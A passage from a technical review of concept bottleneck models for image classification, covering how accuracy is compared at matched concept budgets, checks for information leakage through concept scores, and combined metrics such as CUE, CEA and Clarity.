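| ViT-L/14, LF-CBM | 97.18 (25.6) | 81.98 (27.3) | 75.44 (27.9) | 50.51 (29.0) | 79.70 (29.5) |
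| ViT-L/14, CF-CBM | 96.35 (26.9) | 82.33 (27.4) | 79.56 (28.5) | 48.55 (29.6) | 79.16 (30.4) |
| ViT-L/14, FCBM | 97.21 (23.2) | 83.63 (28.8) | 80.52 (29.3) | 51.39 (29.7) | 80.62 (29.4) |

FCBM comes first in eight of the ten comparisons, but several of its wins are effectively ties. With the ResNet-50 backbone, it leads LF-CBM on CIFAR-100 by 0.15 points, which is less than the 0.41-point standard deviation of its own accuracy across three runs, and it uses over four more concepts per class. Its 0.31-point lead on ImageNet is also too small to count as a clear win.

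The ImageNet result with ViT-L/14 is more reliable, because FCBM leads LF-CBM by 0.92 points at almost exactly the same NEC, and that lead is about three times the standard deviation. PCBM has the lowest accuracy in nine of the ten comparisons despite having the highest NEC in all of them, so comparing the models at exactly the same NEC would probably make PCBM look worse.

Du and colleagues fairly describe FCBM's accuracy as comparable to the best existing methods. But a budget of 30 is generous, and the comparison has no random baseline, so the scores can't show how much the content of the concepts matters.

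### Trees at NEC = 5 and NEC = 3

Wang and Paschke's tree, the Concept Flow Model, offers a direct before-and-after view of matching. They compared it with PCBM on CIFAR-10, first without a sparsity penalty and then with each model's penalty tuned to reach the same NEC:

| Setting | PCBM (%) | Tree (%) | Tree's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty (PCBM at NEC = 57, tree at NEC = 7) | 91.36 | 91.68 | 0.32 |
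| NEC = 5 | 85.85 | 90.66 | 4.81 |
| NEC = 3 | 84.41 | 90.61 | 6.20 |

The tree goes from a near tie to a clear lead, but the budgets may not be equal. Both models start with 60 concepts. Each branching point in the tree separates at least two classes, so each concept used there lies on the path to at least two of the ten classes. If NEC counted every concept on a class's path, the average would be at least 60 × 2 / 10 = 12. The reported value is 7 before any penalty, so the count for trees must leave out some of those concepts. A tree at a reported NEC of 5 may therefore use more than five concepts per class. An undercount would also help explain why the tree loses only about one point as its reported NEC falls from 7 to 3.

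PCBM's reported NEC of 57 is also slightly odd, because a dense layer over 60 concepts should have an NEC of 60. The difference implies that very small weights counted as zero. In a related experiment, Wang and Paschke treated weights below 0.01 as near zero.

The concept lists also differed. PCBM's came from a database of word associations, while the tree used concepts that GPT-3 had written for LaBo. LaBo with a sparse final layer would have been a better baseline because it would have isolated the effect of the tree. The test covers one easy dataset and does not show how much of the lead comes from the tree.

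### What the K in "ANEC-K" counts

*Hyperbolic Concept Bottleneck Models* (Uyterlinde, Mishra and Mettes, 2026) also uses the ANEC label, but its figures probably rest on a different count. Its model, HypCBM, places images and concepts in hyperbolic space, which suits branching hierarchies because the available room grows exponentially with distance from the centre. Each concept has a cone, and broad concepts such as "animal" have wider cones than narrow ones such as "dog". A concept's score is above zero only if the image lies far enough inside its cone, so most scores are zero for any one image.

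The HypCBM paper reports accuracy as "ANEC-K", citing Srivastava and colleagues for the measure, and describes K as a budget of "active concepts". Elsewhere it calls a concept active when its score for an image is above zero. If K counts these concepts, K = 5 means that five concepts per image determine the scores of all the classes. At NEC = 5, each class instead has its own five or so concepts, and an ImageNet model can use thousands of concepts for a single photograph. HypCBM also has a sparse final layer, so K could conceivably be a count of weights.

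The reported scores support the per-image reading of K. Uyterlinde and colleagues ran LF-CBM on ImageNet with a version of CLIP whose features give 78.5% accuracy without a bottleneck. At K = 5, it scored 17.4%. In the 2024 tests, LF-CBM scored 52.88% at NEC = 5 with a weaker version of CLIP. A better backbone is unlikely to lower accuracy by 35 points at the same budget, so K and NEC almost certainly limit different things. HypCBM's ImageNet score of 17.9% at K = 5 should therefore not be compared with VLG-CBM's 59.74%.

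Comparisons within the paper are more useful because the models share a concept list and a budget. With the same hyperbolic backbone on ImageNet, HypCBM and LF-CBM score almost the same without a budget, at 58.1% and 57.9%. At K = 10, HypCBM scores 34.6% and LF-CBM 15.5%.

The hyperbolic backbone may put LF-CBM at a disadvantage, because its training arranged concepts in cones, which LF-CBM doesn't use. On CIFAR-100 at K = 5, LF-CBM scored 25.6% with the hyperbolic backbone and 39.7% with an ordinary CLIP trained on the same 20 million images. HypCBM scored 44.3%, about 19 points above the first result and 5 above the second.

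### What else has to match

LF-CBM's results on CUB show how far a score can move when the method and the dataset stay the same:

| Tested by | Backbone | Budget | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Srivastava and colleagues | CLIP ResNet-50 | NEC = 5 | 31.35 |
| Srivastava and colleagues | ResNet-18 trained on CUB | NEC = 5 | 53.51 |
| De Santis and colleagues | ResNet-18 trained on CUB | NCC = 5 | 58.08 |
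| Du and colleagues | ResNet-50 | NEC = 29.4 | 56.91 |
| Du and colleagues | CLIP ViT-L/14 | NEC = 27.9 | 75.44 |

The backbone makes the biggest difference. At NEC = 5, replacing CLIP's ResNet-50 with a smaller network trained on birds adds 22 points of accuracy. The smaller network comes within four points of Du and colleagues' ResNet-50, which uses almost six times the budget. A new method tested on a bird-trained network would appear to beat older CLIP results even if its concepts were no better. Reporting each backbone's accuracy without a bottleneck helps readers spot this.

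Bottleneck size matters because a longer list gives a sparse layer more concepts to select from. In De Santis and colleagues' tests on CUB, LF-CBM had 208 concepts, M-CBM 278, class-agnostic VLG-CBM 535 and DN-CBM either 4,096 or 8,192. On ISIC2018, LF-CBM had only 35. Giving each model a random baseline of its own size is better than forcing every method to use the same number of concepts, which would be artificial because finding a good list is part of each method. The 2024 baseline on CUB had 512 directions, more than twice LF-CBM's number of concepts, which made it unfairly hard for LF-CBM to beat.

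Papers that use the same dataset may split it differently. CUB's standard split has 5,994 training photographs, or about 30 per species. Wang and Paschke set aside a fifth of them for validation and trained on 4,795, while De Santis and colleagues set aside a tenth. Du and colleagues report a training set of 4,900. With so few photographs per species, removing several from each could plausibly lower accuracy by more than the difference between two good methods.

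Finally, the count has to be defined the same way for every model. NEC = 5 and NCC = 5 are different budgets, and an NEC that ignores weights below 0.01 is looser than one that requires exact zeros. LF-CBM scored almost five points higher in De Santis and colleagues' test than in the 2024 test with the same kind of backbone. The looser budget probably explains some of that difference, but the teams also trained the model separately, so it's impossible to tell how much from the published figures.

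## When a low count misleads, and the checks that reveal it

A comparison can favor a model whose concepts don't mean what their names suggest, even when budgets, backbones and data match. NEC and NCC depend only on weights and concept scores, so they can't show whether the score for "striped wings" responds to striped wings or to something else.

### Concepts that stand in for classes

VLG-CBM had the highest accuracy at NEC = 5 in the 2024 comparison, but its results on CUB look odd. With the bird-trained backbone, its accuracy at NEC = 5 was almost the same as its average over budgets from 5 to 30, so extra concepts barely improved its accuracy. Both figures were within a percentage point of the original network's accuracy.

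The likely cause is class-conditioned annotation, which De Santis and colleagues examined on this dataset. VLG-CBM runs its object detector for a concept only on photographs of species for which the language model listed that concept, and it labels all other photographs as not showing it. If "striped wings" is listed only for the cactus wren, every other bird with striped wings is labelled as lacking them, and the concept layer can fit these labels best by learning to recognise cactus wrens. The "striped wings" concept then detects cactus wrens, and the final layer needs only one nonzero weight to use it.

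To test this, De Santis and colleagues replaced every concept name with "bird" and a random English word, such as "bird pizza". The word "bird" made the detector more likely to find something in the picture. They kept the number of concepts and their assignment to species the same, and ran VLG-CBM's own code. At an NCC of about 1.5, the model came close to the original network's accuracy with both the random phrases and real concepts, and changing the size of the budget made little difference.

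When the detector looked for every concept in every photograph, the trade-off between accuracy and budget returned. Accuracy fell substantially with both lists, and real concepts did slightly better than random phrases at small budgets. De Santis and colleagues ran the same test on M-CBM, which doesn't assign concepts to classes. Real concepts were more accurate than random phrases at an NCC of 3 to 5, but the two were similar from about 10 up. M-CBM's accuracy at NCC = 5 is therefore some evidence that its concepts matter, but its average accuracy over budgets up to 30 is much weaker evidence.

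The random directions in the 2024 tables could not expose this problem because they involve no labels. The random phrases have to go in before the labelling step, because renaming the concepts of a finished model would not change its predictions. The check therefore costs about as much as building the model. Labelling for M-CBM costs about $0.14 per concept, so a random rerun would cost about $39 for CUB's 278 concepts and $370 for ImageNet's 2,648.

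A plot of accuracy against budget is a warning sign that takes less work to check, provided that the plot extends below five concepts. Above NCC = 5, accuracy on CUB changes little for both M-CBM and class-conditioned VLG-CBM, but only class-conditioned VLG-CBM is still accurate with one or two concepts. Few birds have a visible feature that no other species shares, so a model that separates 200 species with so few concepts is suspect.

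Another easy check is how many classes share each concept. At NEC = 5, a CUB model has 1,000 nonzero weights. VLG-CBM spread them over about 662 concepts in Schrodi and colleagues' counts, or 1.5 species per concept, while M-CBM spread them over 253, or about four. Low sharing is expected if concepts stand in for classes, but it is also normal when there are few classes. On the seven skin-lesion categories of ISIC2018, M-CBM's concepts served only 1.2 classes each.

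(M-CBM's labels could carry extra information by another route. When GPT-4.1 labels images for a concept, it also sees the 25 images that most strongly activate the original autoencoder unit, and these may share something besides the named concept. De Santis and colleagues tested this on CUB by replacing five of the 25 with images that showed a different attribute. GPT-4.1 then wrongly reported the named attribute in 23.2% of new images with that other attribute, against 19.8% of ordinary images without the named one. The difference is small enough to be chance. But this is milder than the case that matters, since in practice all 25 images could show the same species.)

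### Few active concepts with large weights

A model can also reach a low count by making its remaining weights larger. *Synthetic Image Detection with CLIP* (Willi, Mathys and Graber, 2026) found this in a model that distinguishes photographs from AI-generated images. The model uses CLIP to score each image against a list of concept phrases, including photographic attributes such as sharpness or saturation. Each concept also has a gate, the learned probability that the model uses it for that image. A penalty pushes the gates towards zero.

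They trained the model with five penalty strengths. The results below are averages over five training runs:

| Penalty strength | Active concepts per image | Largest weight | Detection (mAP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.00001 | 72.6 | 6 | 0.84 |
| 0.0001 | 13.7 | 13 | 0.88 |
| 0.0003 | 6.7 | 21 | 0.87 |
| 0.001 | 1.8 | 32 | 0.84 |
| 0.01 | 0.2 | 51 | 0.84 |

The last column is mean average precision (mAP), which measures how well the model ranks generated images above real ones. A perfect ranking scores 1, and a random one scores about 0.5 here because the test set has as many images from each generator as real photographs. The number of active concepts fell from 72.6 to 0.2 and the largest weight grew from 6 to 51, but detection was as good at the end as at the start.

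An average of 0.2 active concepts means that at least 80% of images have none. If inactive gates blocked everything, those images would all get the same score, and an mAP of 0.84 would be hard to explain. Most likely, a gate counts as active only above some cut-off, and gates below it still let a little through. At the strongest penalty, the gate probabilities for an average image add up to 0.29, which is more than the active gates could contribute. A gate that is 2% open and has a weight of 51 has about the same effect as a fully open gate with a weight of 1.

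Willi and colleagues therefore treat the number of active concepts as only a rough guide to an explanation's complexity. This number is also a different measure from NEC and NCC. NEC depends only on the final layer's weights, so it would not have fallen as the gates closed. NCC would be more informative if each contribution included the gate. Multiplying every weight by ten leaves each concept's share of the score unchanged, so large weights alone can't lower NCC. With the gate included, many slightly open gates would also show up in NCC once they together supplied more than 5% of the score.

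NEC has a similar weakness when it excludes weights below a cut-off, because a concept with very large logits can contribute a lot through a small weight. Rescaling each concept's logits to unit variance prevents this.

The check is to look at how much each concept contributes, as well as the count. If the largest weights grow as the count falls, a further test is to set every gate counted as inactive to exactly zero, refit the final layer and measure accuracy again. Any accuracy lost in this test came from concepts that the count left out.

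A short list of concepts can be unstable, so it is also worth retraining the model with different random seeds. Willi and colleagues compared the top 30 concepts from different runs at the penalty that gave the best detection. The average Jaccard index (shared concepts divided by all distinct concepts in the two lists) was about 0.24, or about 12 shared concepts out of 30. Detection and the number of active concepts hardly changed between runs, so a reader could not have told from either that the explanation depended on the seed.

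### Accurate predictions from the wrong concepts

A model may predict well from few concepts even when most of them are absent from the image. *Clarity* (Panousis and Marcos, 2026) measures how often this happens. Its models also have a gate for each concept and image, but Panousis and Marcos set inactive gates to zero and refitted the final layer before testing.

They used two datasets in which people had labelled the attributes of each image: CUB, with its full list of 312 attributes, and SUN, with 102 attributes and 14,340 photographs of scenes in about 700 categories. To check whether the concepts were right, they measured precision, the share of a model's active concepts that the human labels mark as present. Precision is one of the three parts of their proposed Clarity score.

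Some models took their concept scores from CLIP's similarity between the image and the attribute's name, and the others used a predictor trained on the human labels. On CUB, CLIP could barely detect the attributes. The smaller version of CLIP had a ROC-AUC (the chance that an image with an attribute scores higher than one without it) of 0.54, compared with 0.5 for guessing and 0.88 for the trained predictor.

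The two kinds of model nevertheless classified birds about equally well. In the table, the number of active concepts is calculated from the reported sparsity. "Yes-or-no accuracy" is the share of all attributes, present or absent, that the model predicts correctly. "Bernoulli" and "ℓ1" are two ways of training the gates.

| Dataset, CLIP version, gates | Concept scores | Class accuracy (%) | Active concepts per image | Precision (%) | Yes-or-no accuracy (%) |
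|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CUB, ViT-B/16, Bernoulli | CLIP similarity | 69.7 | 14 | 19.6 | 87.2 |
| CUB, ViT-B/16, Bernoulli | Trained predictor | 69.6 | 12 | 52.7 | 90.1 |
| CUB, ViT-L/14, Bernoulli | CLIP similarity | 76.4 | 14 | 18.2 | 87.1 |
| CUB, ViT-L/14, Bernoulli | Trained predictor | 77.5 | 11 | 53.8 | 90.2 |
| SUN, ViT-B/16, ℓ1 | CLIP similarity | 55.4 | 19 | 15.3 | 80.2 |
| SUN, ViT-B/16, ℓ1 | Trained predictor | 51.6 | 19 | 22.7 | 83.3 |

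The first two rows are the clearest case, because class accuracy differs by only 0.1 points and both models use about a dozen concepts, but roughly six of those concepts are right in one model and fewer than three in the other. On SUN, the model with less precise concepts classifies more accurately.

Yes-or-no accuracy hides most of the difference. The CUB figures imply that an average photograph shows about 31 of the 312 attributes, so a model that marked every attribute absent would score about 90%. The same calculation for SUN gives about seven of 102 attributes, so marking them all absent would score about 93%, well above both models in the table.

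These base rates also help in judging precision. Picking attributes at random on CUB would give a precision of about 10%, so the models using CLIP similarity do only about twice as well as chance. Panousis and Marcos also ran several established methods with CUB's attributes as the concept list:

| Model | Class accuracy (%) | Active concepts per image | Precision (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard CBM, trained on human labels | 61.7 | 20 | 65.3 |
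| LF-CBM | 70.1 | 12 | 16.9 |
| PCBM | 55.5 | 52 | 10.9 |
| Sparse-CBM | 34.2 | 51 | 10.0 |

PCBM identified more than half the birds correctly, although its active concepts were hardly more likely to be present than randomly chosen ones. LF-CBM was more accurate than the standard model but far less precise. Panousis and Marcos point out that some of these methods are meant for much longer, automatically generated concept lists, so this test may not show them at their best.

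Precision can fall even when a model uses a concept sensibly. A gate shows that the model uses a concept, but the concept need not be present in the image, so a model that relied on the absence of a red breast could lose precision. Precision also ignores concepts that the model missed. Panousis and Marcos chose this deliberately, because a short explanation can be useful without listing everything in the picture.

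The labels can be wrong too. A single non-expert supplied each CUB attribute label, and distinctions such as red versus rufous are hard to make. When De Santis and colleagues had GPT-4.1 label CUB images one at a time, it agreed with the human labels only 74% of the time. Some concepts counted as errors may therefore be correct. The trained predictor also has an advantage because it was trained and evaluated on the same kind of labels, so it could learn any consistent mistakes in them. This advantage probably explains some of the gap in precision, but it is unlikely to explain most of it because CLIP's ROC-AUC is near chance.

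A weaker version of the check is possible without human labels. De Santis and colleagues had each method's labelling model annotate test images, then measured how well the concept layer predicted those labels. On CUB, the average ROC-AUC was 90% for M-CBM and 62% for class-agnostic VLG-CBM, and its worst tenth of concepts averaged 46%, below the 50% expected from guessing. VLG-CBM still classified 69% of the birds correctly at NCC = 5. In one explanation, it correctly identified a great grey shrike partly because the image did not show a "large black spider".

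A high score on this test shows only that the concept layer can reproduce the labels, not that the labels are correct. Class-conditioned labels would probably score high because they are easy to predict from the class.

### Leakage at a small budget

De Santis and colleagues acknowledge that a small NCC reduces leakage but does not eliminate it, since models trained on random words still score far above chance. They suggest that more bottleneck layers might make it harder for information to get through, but did not test this.

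De Santis and colleagues found similar evidence when they replaced GPT-4.1 with InternVL3.5. On CUB, the switch cut the average ROC-AUC of the concepts from 90% to 74%, but accuracy at NCC = 5 fell by only 2.3 points. On ImageNet, ROC-AUC fell from 89% to 71%, and accuracy fell by 15.4 points. Both models also lost about a third of their concepts. The researchers suggest that CUB may be more prone to leakage because separating its classes takes less information. If so, good accuracy at NCC = 5 is weaker evidence of good concepts on CUB than on ImageNet. The comparison is only suggestive, because GPT-4.1 and InternVL3.5 each graded the concepts it had labelled.

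### Shuffling the concept labels

*Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* tests for leakage by randomly reassigning each training image's whole list of concept labels to another image. Each concept stays just as common and occurs in the same combinations, but the labels now give no information about the image or its class. A model retrained on the shuffled labels should do no better than guessing if it depends on the meaning of its concepts.

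The paper also tests the effect of a user replacing concept scores with their true values. This should help a model that uses the concepts as named and may hurt one that relies on other information in the scores. The table gives accuracy (in %) on CIFAR-100, where guessing gives 1%. LC-CBM, the paper's own model, uses yes-or-no concepts and learns which tend to occur together.

| Model | Shuffled labels | True labels | True labels, 50 concepts corrected |
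|---|---|---|---|
| LC-CBM | 1.0 | 65.5 | 67.5 |
| Standard CBM with yes-or-no concepts | 1.0 | 62.0 | 64.0 |
| LF-CBM | 65.3 | 64.8 | 61.2 |

LF-CBM is as accurate with shuffled labels as with true ones, probably for the same reason that Theorem 4.1 holds. Its concept layer learns 892 more or less arbitrary directions, and together their scores preserve most of the information in the backbone's features. The two models with yes-or-no concepts fall to chance accuracy because shuffled labels let them learn only how common each concept is, which is the same for every image.

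LF-CBM normally discards concepts that its layer can't learn. This filter would have removed every concept in the shuffled version, so the test had to run without it. The experiment therefore shows that LF-CBM's final layer can do without meaningful concepts, but not that it ignores them when they are available. The test also used LF-CBM's standard code instead of a budget of five. Repeating it at NEC = 5 would show how much of the 65% remains.

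The correction test has a different weakness. LF-CBM has no yes-or-no scores to correct, so the paper replaced each score with the average for training images that had the same label. The final layer was not trained on inputs like these, which may explain some of the fall in accuracy. The "true" labels also contain mistakes because they came from CLIP.

Passing the shuffling test doesn't rule out leakage either. Class-conditioned VLG-CBM might well pass, with its accuracy falling to chance, because shuffling would remove the link between concept and class that it depends on. The random-word rerun keeps that link and changes only the names, so the two tests detect different problems.

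### The LEAK score

*If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* proposes a score for the whole bottleneck. It compares how well the class can be predicted from the model's concept scores and from the true concept labels, beginning with the concepts that should be least useful:

1. Rank the k concepts by how strongly their true labels correlate with the class, weakest first.
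2. Take the first ℓ concepts and train two linear classifiers to predict the class, one using the true labels and the other using the model's scores.
3. Subtract the first classifier's F1 score from the second's. F1 combines precision and the share of cases found, and its maximum is 1. Call the difference gap_ℓ.
4. Repeat for every ℓ from 1 to k, count negative gaps as zero, and average.
5. Divide by Z, which is 1 minus the average F1 score from the true labels, so that the highest possible result is 1.

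As a formula:

LEAK = (1/(k·Z)) Σ_ℓ max(gap_ℓ, 0)

With invented numbers for four concepts:

| Concepts used | F1 from true labels | F1 from model scores | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 | 0.40 | 0.30 |
| 2 | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.30 |
| 3 | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.10 |
| 4 | 0.80 | 0.75 | −0.05 |

The positive gaps add up to 0.70, or 0.175 on average. The average F1 from the true labels is 0.40, so Z is 0.60 and LEAK is about 0.29. Most of the leakage comes from the first two concepts. Their true values are weak predictors of the class, so scores that predict it well must contain other information.

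LEAK depends on the concept layer, not the final layer, so a frozen concept layer gets the same LEAK at NEC = 5 as at NEC = 500, even though the final layer can use fewer scores at the smaller budget. One could measure leakage under a budget by computing LEAK using only the concepts with nonzero weights. This would still miss part of the effect of a small budget, because the linear classifiers can combine all those concepts for every class.

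Noisy labels can also raise LEAK. If annotators often mistake a wing colour and the model gets it right, the model's scores will predict the species better than the labels do, and the difference will be counted as leakage. Label quality is a known problem on CUB, so a moderate LEAK value there would be hard to interpret.

### Leakage about the class and about other concepts

LEAK doesn't show how much of the extra information is inter-concept leakage, where one concept's score encodes another concept. For example, the score for "bangs" in a photograph of a face might also encode hair colour. Someone who corrected the "bangs" score would then also change the model's information about hair colour.

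The same paper measures this mixing with a disentanglement score. A random forest predicts each true concept from the model's scores, which shows how useful each score is for each true concept. Let P_ij be the share of score i's usefulness that goes to true concept j. The disentanglement of score i is

D_i = 1 + Σ_j P_ij log_k P_ij

D_i is 1 when the score helps predict only one concept and 0 when it helps predict all k equally. With four concepts and shares of 70%, 10%, 10% and 10%, D_i is about 0.32. Disentanglement doesn't measure whether a score matches its name. A score for "bangs" that tracked only hair colour would still get a 1, so disentanglement is best read alongside concept accuracy.

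The paper applied its measures to LaBo, LF-CBM and VLG-CBM on three datasets with expert labels. Neither prediction accuracy nor concept accuracy was strongly correlated with concept quality. The usual two accuracy figures can therefore miss problems that these measures detect, even when used together.

### Whether leakage is always bad

Researchers disagree about how strictly to prevent leakage, as the title *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* suggests. A concept list may leave out something the task requires, and a model without leakage then cannot use it. *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* notes that it is unclear whether developers should always avoid leakage, because in some settings leakage has made models more robust when people correct their concepts.

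In *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models*, changing a standard model from continuous to yes-or-no concepts lowered accuracy by only 0.3 points on CUB, 0.8 on CIFAR-10 and 1.3 on CIFAR-100. But those models used between 112 and 892 concepts. The loss could be much larger with only a handful of concepts per class, because each yes-or-no answer carries so little information.

Another option is to carry the extra information in a second, unnamed pathway alongside the concepts, as in models that Panousis and Marcos describe. This leaves less reason to encode that information in the concept scores, but it makes the model partly a black box. NEC and NCC don't count this pathway unless developers include it, so a paper should report how much the pathway contributes.

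How much leakage matters depends on what the model is for. It may be acceptable to someone who mainly wants accurate predictions and checks that corrections work. It is more serious for someone who reads a list of five concepts as the reason for a decision, because the information behind the decision may not match any of the five names.

### What the counts detect and what each check adds

| Problem | NEC | NCC | Check | What the check requires |
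|---|---|---|---|---|
| Many concepts contribute to each class | Detects it | Detects it if they supply enough of the score | None needed | – |
| Concepts stand in for classes | Misses it | Misses it | Replace names with random words before labelling, and plot accuracy down to one or two concepts | A second run of the whole method |
| Inactive gates still pass information | Ignores gates | Detects it if contributions include gates and the total is large enough | Set inactive gates to zero, refit and retest | Access to the gates and final layer |
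| The list changes between training runs | Misses it | Misses it | Compare the top concepts across seeds | Several training runs |
| Active concepts are absent from the image | Misses it | Misses it | Measure precision and compare it with random selection | Concept labels for each test image |
| The final layer works without meaningful concepts | Limits it but doesn't measure it | Limits it but doesn't measure it | Retrain on shuffled concept labels at the same budget | Training labels or scores for concepts |
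| Scores carry extra information about the class | Limits its use but doesn't measure it | Limits its use but doesn't measure it | Compute LEAK on the used concepts | Reliable true concept labels |
| Scores carry information about other concepts | Misses it | Misses it | Measure disentanglement | Reliable true concept labels |

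## Scores that combine accuracy and concept count

The counts and checks described so far give several numbers per model, and these often rank models differently. A model with 90% accuracy and 500 concepts, for example, is not clearly better or worse than one with 88% accuracy and 60 concepts. Some researchers therefore combine the numbers into a single score, which always produces a ranking and lets a program choose a model's settings automatically.

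When there are several measures, researchers often look for the Pareto frontier, the set of models that no other model beats on one measure without losing on another. A model with near-perfect accuracy and very few active concepts could be on that frontier even if none of those concepts were in the image. Panousis and Marcos consider such a model a failure, which is another reason they want a score that drops to zero when any of its components does.

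### Concept Utilization Efficiency

Shang, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *Incremental Residual Concept Bottleneck Models*, proposed Concept Utilization Efficiency (CUE) together with a model called Res-CBM. Res-CBM starts from a list of simple words, learns extra unnamed directions to cover what the list misses, and turns each direction into a word from a larger pool. The score is

CUE = 10,000 × accuracy / (N × L)

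where accuracy is between 0 and 1, N is the number of concepts and L is the average number of letters in a concept's name. For Res-CBM on CIFAR-10, this is 10,000 × 0.8803 / (247 × 7), or 5.09. Other models in the same test scored:

| Model | Accuracy (%) | Concepts | Letters per concept | CUE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PCBM | 80.4 | 175 | 9 | 5.11 |
| Res-CBM | 88.0 | 247 | 7 | 5.09 |
| LF-CBM | 86.8 | 143 | 12 | 5.06 |
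| LaBo, 10 concepts per class | 84.9 | 100 | 27 | 3.14 |
| LaBo, 30 concepts per class | 87.5 | 300 | 26 | 1.12 |

The smaller LaBo model has the fewest concepts but a low score, because its concepts are phrases of about 27 letters. Renaming them with seven-letter words would raise its CUE to 12.1, more than twice that of any other model in the table, without changing any of its predictions.

Including length makes sense because a developer could otherwise shorten a list of concepts by packing more into each entry. Shang and colleagues point out that a phrase such as "small, black insect with six legs" bundles several concepts together. But the number of letters is a poor measure of complexity, since "rufous" has twice as many as "red" and is no more complex.

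CUE also gives accuracy too little weight. If the number of concepts doubles, accuracy must double too to keep the score the same, which is impossible for any model already above 50%. PCBM comes first in the table despite being almost eight points less accurate than Res-CBM. A model with one seven-letter concept that guessed at random, with 10% accuracy, would score 143.

Shang and colleagues also suggest a range for the number of concepts. Telling n classes apart takes at least log₂ n yes-or-no concepts. They argue for using fewer than d, the number of backbone features, because even d random concepts lose no information. For CIFAR-10 with CLIP's ResNet-50, the range is 4 to 1,023.

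### Concept-Efficient Accuracy

Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Partially Shared Concept Bottleneck Models*, object that CUE has no clear upper bound and depends on how the concepts are worded. Their alternative, Concept-Efficient Accuracy (CEA), uses the same log₂ minimum:

CEA = accuracy / (log_k m)^β

Here m is the number of concepts, and k is log₂ of the number of classes, rounded up. The exponent β sets the strength of the penalty for extra concepts, and Zhao and colleagues use 0.25. When m equals k, the logarithm is 1 and CEA equals accuracy.

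CIFAR-10 has ten classes, and log₂ 10 is 3.3, so k = 4. Zhao and colleagues' own model, PS-CBM, has an accuracy of 89.8% and a CEA of 68.5%, which together imply about 60 concepts:

1. log₄ 60 = 2.95
2. 2.95^0.25 = 1.31
3. 89.8 / 1.31 = 68.5

LaBo's accuracy of 87.5% and CEA of 60.1% imply about 500 concepts, since log₄ 500 is 4.48, the fourth root of 4.48 is 1.455, and 87.5 / 1.455 is 60.1. PS-CBM's CEA is 8.4 points higher. With 500 concepts, PS-CBM's CEA would have been 61.7%, so 6.8 points of the lead come from its shorter concept list and 1.6 from its higher accuracy.

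PS-CBM gets its short list by sharing concepts between classes. GPT-4o lists visible features from a few pictures of each class. The method then merges concepts whose CLIP scores are nearly identical across the images, so one concept such as "four legs" can serve several animals. With the ResNet-50 version of CLIP, PS-CBM had the highest accuracy and CEA on all 11 datasets tested. It averaged about 78% accuracy with 545 concepts, while DN-CBM averaged about 76% with 8,192.

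(These averages come from the results for each dataset. The paper's summary table gives slightly different figures for several models, including 77.3% for DN-CBM.)

CEA doesn't measure whether PS-CBM's concepts match their names, and they may not, because PS-CBM labels a concept as present only in images of the classes it belongs to (class-conditioned annotation). Merging reduces the problem, because a concept shared by several classes can't act as a label for just one of them. But PS-CBM also keeps up to eight concepts per class that no other class shares. VLG-CBM, which comes second on CIFAR-10 with a CEA of 67.4%, has the same weakness.

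### Whether the score is bounded

CEA is bounded with a best value of 1, as Zhao and colleagues describe it, only when m is at least k. With two concepts on CIFAR-10, log₄ 2 is 0.5 and its fourth root is 0.84, so a model with 90% accuracy would have a CEA of 1.07. With one concept, the logarithm is zero, so the formula divides by zero. CEA is also undefined for any task with two classes, because k is then 1 and logarithms to base 1 don't exist.

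Even one concept can separate any number of classes, because the final layer in these models, including PS-CBM, takes continuous logits as input. Fewer than k concepts would be too few if each gave only a yes or a no. Suppose a single logit x is always close to the number of the correct class, from 1 to 10. If class r has a weight of r and a constant of −r²/2, its score is rx − r²/2. This is highest for the class whose number is nearest to x, so the model is always right. No real concept would behave like this, but a concept layer that leaked class information could come close, and CEA would then be at its highest.

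Zhao and colleagues tested no models with so few concepts, so this flaw doesn't affect their results. Setting m to k whenever it is smaller would restore the bound, but tasks with two classes would still need a different formula.

### Which concepts the score counts

In CEA, m is the length of the whole concept list. For DN-CBM, m is 8,192, although the model's autoencoder leaves most of those concepts inactive on any one image. A sparse final layer doesn't lower m either, so two models with the same accuracy and the same list get the same score even if one uses five concepts per class and the other uses hundreds.

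CEA and accuracy at a fixed NEC can therefore rank the same two methods in opposite orders. On CIFAR-10, LM4CV has a CEA of 62.8% and LaBo 60.1%. At NEC = 5, Srivastava and colleagues measured 53.7% accuracy for LM4CV and 78.7% for LaBo. LM4CV's dense layer could use 50 concepts in the CEA test but only five in the NEC test. Which comparison matters more depends on whether someone has to check the whole concept list or read a single explanation.

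### Whether NEC requires changes to training

Zhao and colleagues object that NEC requires changes during training and tuning of settings, whereas CEA works on any finished model. The objection is only partly fair, because NEC can also be computed for a finished model. Holding NEC at a target does take extra work, but only the final layer has to be refitted.

The extra work would be small for PS-CBM, because Zhao and colleagues already fit its final layer with GLM-SAGA and would only need to try more penalty strengths. The complaint is stronger for methods without such a layer. Srivastava and colleagues had to give LaBo a new final layer, so they weren't testing quite the same model. Hitting a target NEC can also be difficult, as Du and colleagues' uneven NEC values showed.

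CEA is convenient, but its formula requires an assumption about how much accuracy an extra concept is worth. Measuring accuracy at several concept budgets shows how much the extra concepts actually improve it.

### How β can reverse a ranking

β is an exchange rate between concepts and accuracy. At β = 0.25, a CIFAR-10 model that went from 60 concepts to 120 would need to raise its accuracy from 89.8% to about 93.4% to keep the same CEA. At β = 0.5, it would need about 97.1%.

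Food101, a set of photographs of 101 dishes, shows how much can depend on this choice. PS-CBM has an accuracy of 83.0% there and Res-CBM 79.3%. Their published CEA scores imply about 585 and 210 concepts, and k is 7. With other values of β, the scores (in %) would be:

| β | PS-CBM | Res-CBM |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (accuracy only) | 83.0 | 79.3 |
| 0.1 | 73.7 | 71.7 |
| 0.25 | 61.7 | 61.6 |
| 0.3 | 58.1 | 58.6 |
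| 0.5 | 45.9 | 47.9 |

The order reverses at a β of about 0.26, just above the 0.25 that Zhao and colleagues chose. PS-CBM's lead at 0.25 is also within the noise. Averaged over five random seeds, its CEA on Food101 was 61.5%, slightly below Res-CBM's single result. PS-CBM's first place on all 11 datasets therefore depends on the choice of β and on chance.

### Clarity

Clarity, from Panousis and Marcos, also includes whether the concepts are right. It is the harmonic mean of three numbers between 0 and 1:

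Clarity = 3 / (1/S + 1/P + 1/A)

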